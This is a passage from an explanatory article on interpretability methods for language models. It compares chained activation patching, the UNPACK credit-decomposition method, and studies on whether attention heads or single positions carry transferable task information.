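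Once the researcher knows which heads to test, the chained test needs only the donor run and three edited runs per pair of prompts. Finding the heads takes most of the computing time, because a search over 1,152 heads and 200 prompt pairs needs about 230,000 patched passes in each direction. Gandikota and colleagues reduced the computation in each pass by storing the keys and values of everything up to the end of the image, which left only 22 of the prompt's 602 positions to recompute. Even so, a model with 36 layers of 32 heads has about 645,000 pairs of an earlier and a later head, so working backwards from the answer one group at a time is more practical than testing every chain.

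Like other patching experiments, the chained test needs matched prompts. Each link also covers only the group of heads tested, so another group may carry the same information without appearing in the chain.

### Recursive decomposition to the input tokens

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) introduces UNPACK, a different approach that needs no donor. UNPACK starts from the score of an answer and divides it among earlier and earlier parts of the model until it reaches the input tokens. A part's credit is the amount it receives.

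The method treats heads and MLPs as the same kind of object. A head selects among source positions with its attention weights, and an MLP selects among its neurons with their activations. UNPACK freezes all these selections at the values from one forward pass, then repeats two steps:

1. Divide a component's credit among its source positions or neurons, according to how far each one's output points along the direction that matters. At the start this is the answer's logit direction, and deeper in the model it is what the whole attention layer or MLP actually wrote.
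2. Pass each share to the earlier components responsible for it. In a head, a third goes to the components that built the key, a third to those that built the query, and a third to those that built the value. In an MLP, the credit goes to the components that drove the neuron's input.

UNPACK uses the query and key as well as the value, so it can follow cases like the star, where the information lies in which position a head selects. Giving each of the three an equal share is a choice, and the paper reports no test of other proportions.

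To divide credit into shares, UNPACK divides by the sum of the contributions, which can be close to zero when positive and negative contributions cancel. It therefore keeps the size of the divisor at no less than 0.8 times the sum of the contributions' absolute values. Along the logit direction (1, 0), the contributions in the five-token example are 0.04, 0.50, −0.25 and 0. They sum to 0.29, but their absolute values sum to 0.79, so the divisor becomes 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.632. This changes the document's credit from 0.50 to 0.23 and the question's from −0.25 to −0.11. The total drops from 0.29 to 0.13.

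A third of the question's −0.11 follows the value branch, and four fifths of that third goes to the earlier head that copied from the document, giving that head a credit of −0.03. With the attention weights held fixed, its actual contribution along this direction is −0.20. UNPACK's credits are useful for ranking routes, but they don't measure the size of the vector that travelled along each one.

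The lower limit on the divisor still improves the results. Chen and colleagues erased input tokens in order of credit on 15 prompts and checked whether the most credited tokens mattered more to the prediction. This held for 53 per cent of the prompts without the limit (chance is 50 per cent) and for all of them with a limit of 0.2 or more.

### The test on indirect-object sentences

Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK's routes on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Alice". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already used patches between prompts to map 26 heads in GPT-2 small that handle this task. Their map also specifies whether one head affects another through the second head's query, key or value, so UNPACK's routes can be checked against it.

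Across 100 prompts, UNPACK ranked the earlier heads that feed each receiving head. The table shows the expected heads' ranks and how often they appeared in the ranking.

| Earlier heads | Receiving heads | Through | Median rank | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| suppress the repeated name | copy a name to the output | query | 1 | 100% |
| detect a repeated token | suppress the repeated name | value | 1 | 95% |
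| continue an earlier pattern | suppress the repeated name | value | 2 | 96% |
| attend to the previous token | continue an earlier pattern | key | 3 | 98% |

The first row is specific to the query. Through the key, the same heads had a median rank of 10 and appeared 48 per cent of the time.

The credit that reaches the input tokens also fits the known mechanism, in which the second "Bob" triggers the heads that suppress the name. When the target was "Bob" rather than "Alice", the first "Bob" received 22.2 per cent of the positive credit and the second only 7.3 per cent.

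The ranks above exclude first-layer heads, which received a lot of credit on every prompt. With those heads included, the first, third and fourth rows fall to ranks 3, 5 and 7. To test whether first-layer heads are involved in the task, Chen and colleagues compared the prompts with similar ones without a repeated name. One of the pattern-continuing heads fell from 3.0 to 0.25 per cent of the credit, while a prominent first-layer head rose from 10.8 to 14.7 per cent. They conclude that the first layer acts like a bias, which contributes whether or not the task is present.

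UNPACK's main advantage is that it runs without a second prompt, but telling task-specific credit from constant credit required one. The credit also describes the computation that took place and doesn't predict what would happen if a component changed. Chen and colleagues recommend using UNPACK alongside patching.

UNPACK needs one forward pass and no gradients or training. The computation after that pass grows with the square of the number of layers, and in proportion to the number of heads and the length of the prompt. The totals for each input token are exact under the method's rules. However, the number of routes multiplies with every layer, so the listing drops any credit below 0.001 and can miss a route made of many weak steps. The method treats the rescaling divisors as constants, drops biases, and assumes that rescaling happens before each attention layer and MLP, as in GPT-2 and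 Pythia.

For a long document, it seems sensible to let UNPACK suggest routes and then confirm the most important ones with chained patches.

### When one head carries no transferable state

Tracing assumes that a head's output holds a specific piece of information that keeps its meaning when moved to another prompt. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested this assumption in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short problems on arithmetic, comparison, digits, dates and times.

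A head in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B looked like the strongest candidate. Removing it damaged the model's answers to questions about adding and subtracting clock times, and restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage. If the head carries the instruction to add, moving its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the addition answer more likely. This patch raised the answer's log-probability by 1.209, but a control patch from a prompt with the same operation as the recipient raised it by 1.338, so the patch had moved something about the prompt in general.

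Quirke lists six single heads and two groups of five heads that passed the repair test at the prompt's tokens, but none transferred the operation cleanly. Restoring one Llama head's output repaired all the damage, but moving that output to another prompt changed the donor answer's log-probability by only 0.001.

These results show that a head can matter and contain readable information about the task without holding a portable instruction, but they don't rule out that such an instruction exists. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. To check whether a similar intervention can work at all, Quirke added a vector known to represent a task. This raised Qwen's success from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. The failed patches all had to overcome an explicit instruction,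 so the difficulty of the test, as well as a lack of content, may explain why they failed. Two of the six heads are in the first layer, where value vectors can't yet contain information from other tokens.

### When one position isn't enough

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) studied prompts that demonstrate a task with examples, such as five words, each followed by the same word in capitals. They averaged residual stream vectors over ten prompts for one task and wrote the averages into a prompt for another. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the vector at a single position never switched the task at any of the 28 layers, even though a simple classifier could identify the task from the last example token with 100 per cent accuracy.

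Replacing many positions at once worked for some tasks. For the best pair, with 50 trials at layer 8, the results were:

| Positions replaced | Answers that switched to the donor's task |
|---|---|
| the examples' inputs | 0% |
| the examples' outputs | 94% |
| all tokens in the examples | 96% |

The 96 per cent is far above the mean for all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, which was 16.7 per cent. Only 7 pairs reached 50 per cent, and 40 stayed below 10. Most pairs had only ten test inputs. Averaging over ten prompts may also have blurred the information at individual positions, though the averaged vectors clearly still carried some information when the researchers replaced them together. In a separate run of 20 trials on the best pair, putting the donor's vectors in shuffled positions still switched 55 per cent of answers, compared with 95 per cent in the correct order. This suggests that the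 position of each vector matters less than how many of them change.

Null results from segment patching need careful interpretation. If patching one token's contribution has no effect, the information may be spread over the whole segment. If patching the whole segment's contribution through one head has no effect, other heads may be reading the same tokens. Cheng and Zhang changed what every later head could read from the examples, which is a much larger edit than replacing one head's segment contribution.

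### What users of the method can reply

Segment patching partly addresses the problem both studies raise, because it lets a researcher replace what many heads read from a whole stretch of text at once. Gandikota and colleagues faced the same problem of scattered information. Replacing the whole residual stream at any single token between the shape word and the colon never changed the answer. They found the relay heads only by replacing the values from all of these tokens together.

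Their results are also direct evidence that some states do transfer. The binding heads' outputs carried a location from one image to another, and the model used it to find a letter that neither unedited run would have given. A location may be easier to transfer than an operation like addition, and their prompts differed in only one word, so this doesn't contradict Quirke's findings.

A claim about one fact also needs less evidence than a claim about a general role. A researcher can say that a head's document contribution carried "Oslo" in a set of prompts without showing that the head performs retrieval in general. But Quirke's controls still apply. In the Lisbon example, one donor could be a question about where a concert takes place, with Oslo as the answer. If its contribution moves the recipient towards Oslo as much as the real donor's does, the patch carries a preference for the word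 "Oslo" and nothing specific to the meeting.

Patching larger groups of heads locates the information less precisely, and patching every position in every head doesn't locate it at all. To limit this problem, Gandikota and colleagues decided in advance to try groups of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads, and to use the smallest that moved at least 80 per cent of answers.

The smallest group of heads that can change an answer may be only part of what the model uses. At the shape word, blocking the binding heads and two closely related heads from attending to the image left the model with 84.9 per cent of its correct answers. Blocking every head reduced this to 40.4 per cent, which means that many heads outside the group performed some of the same function.
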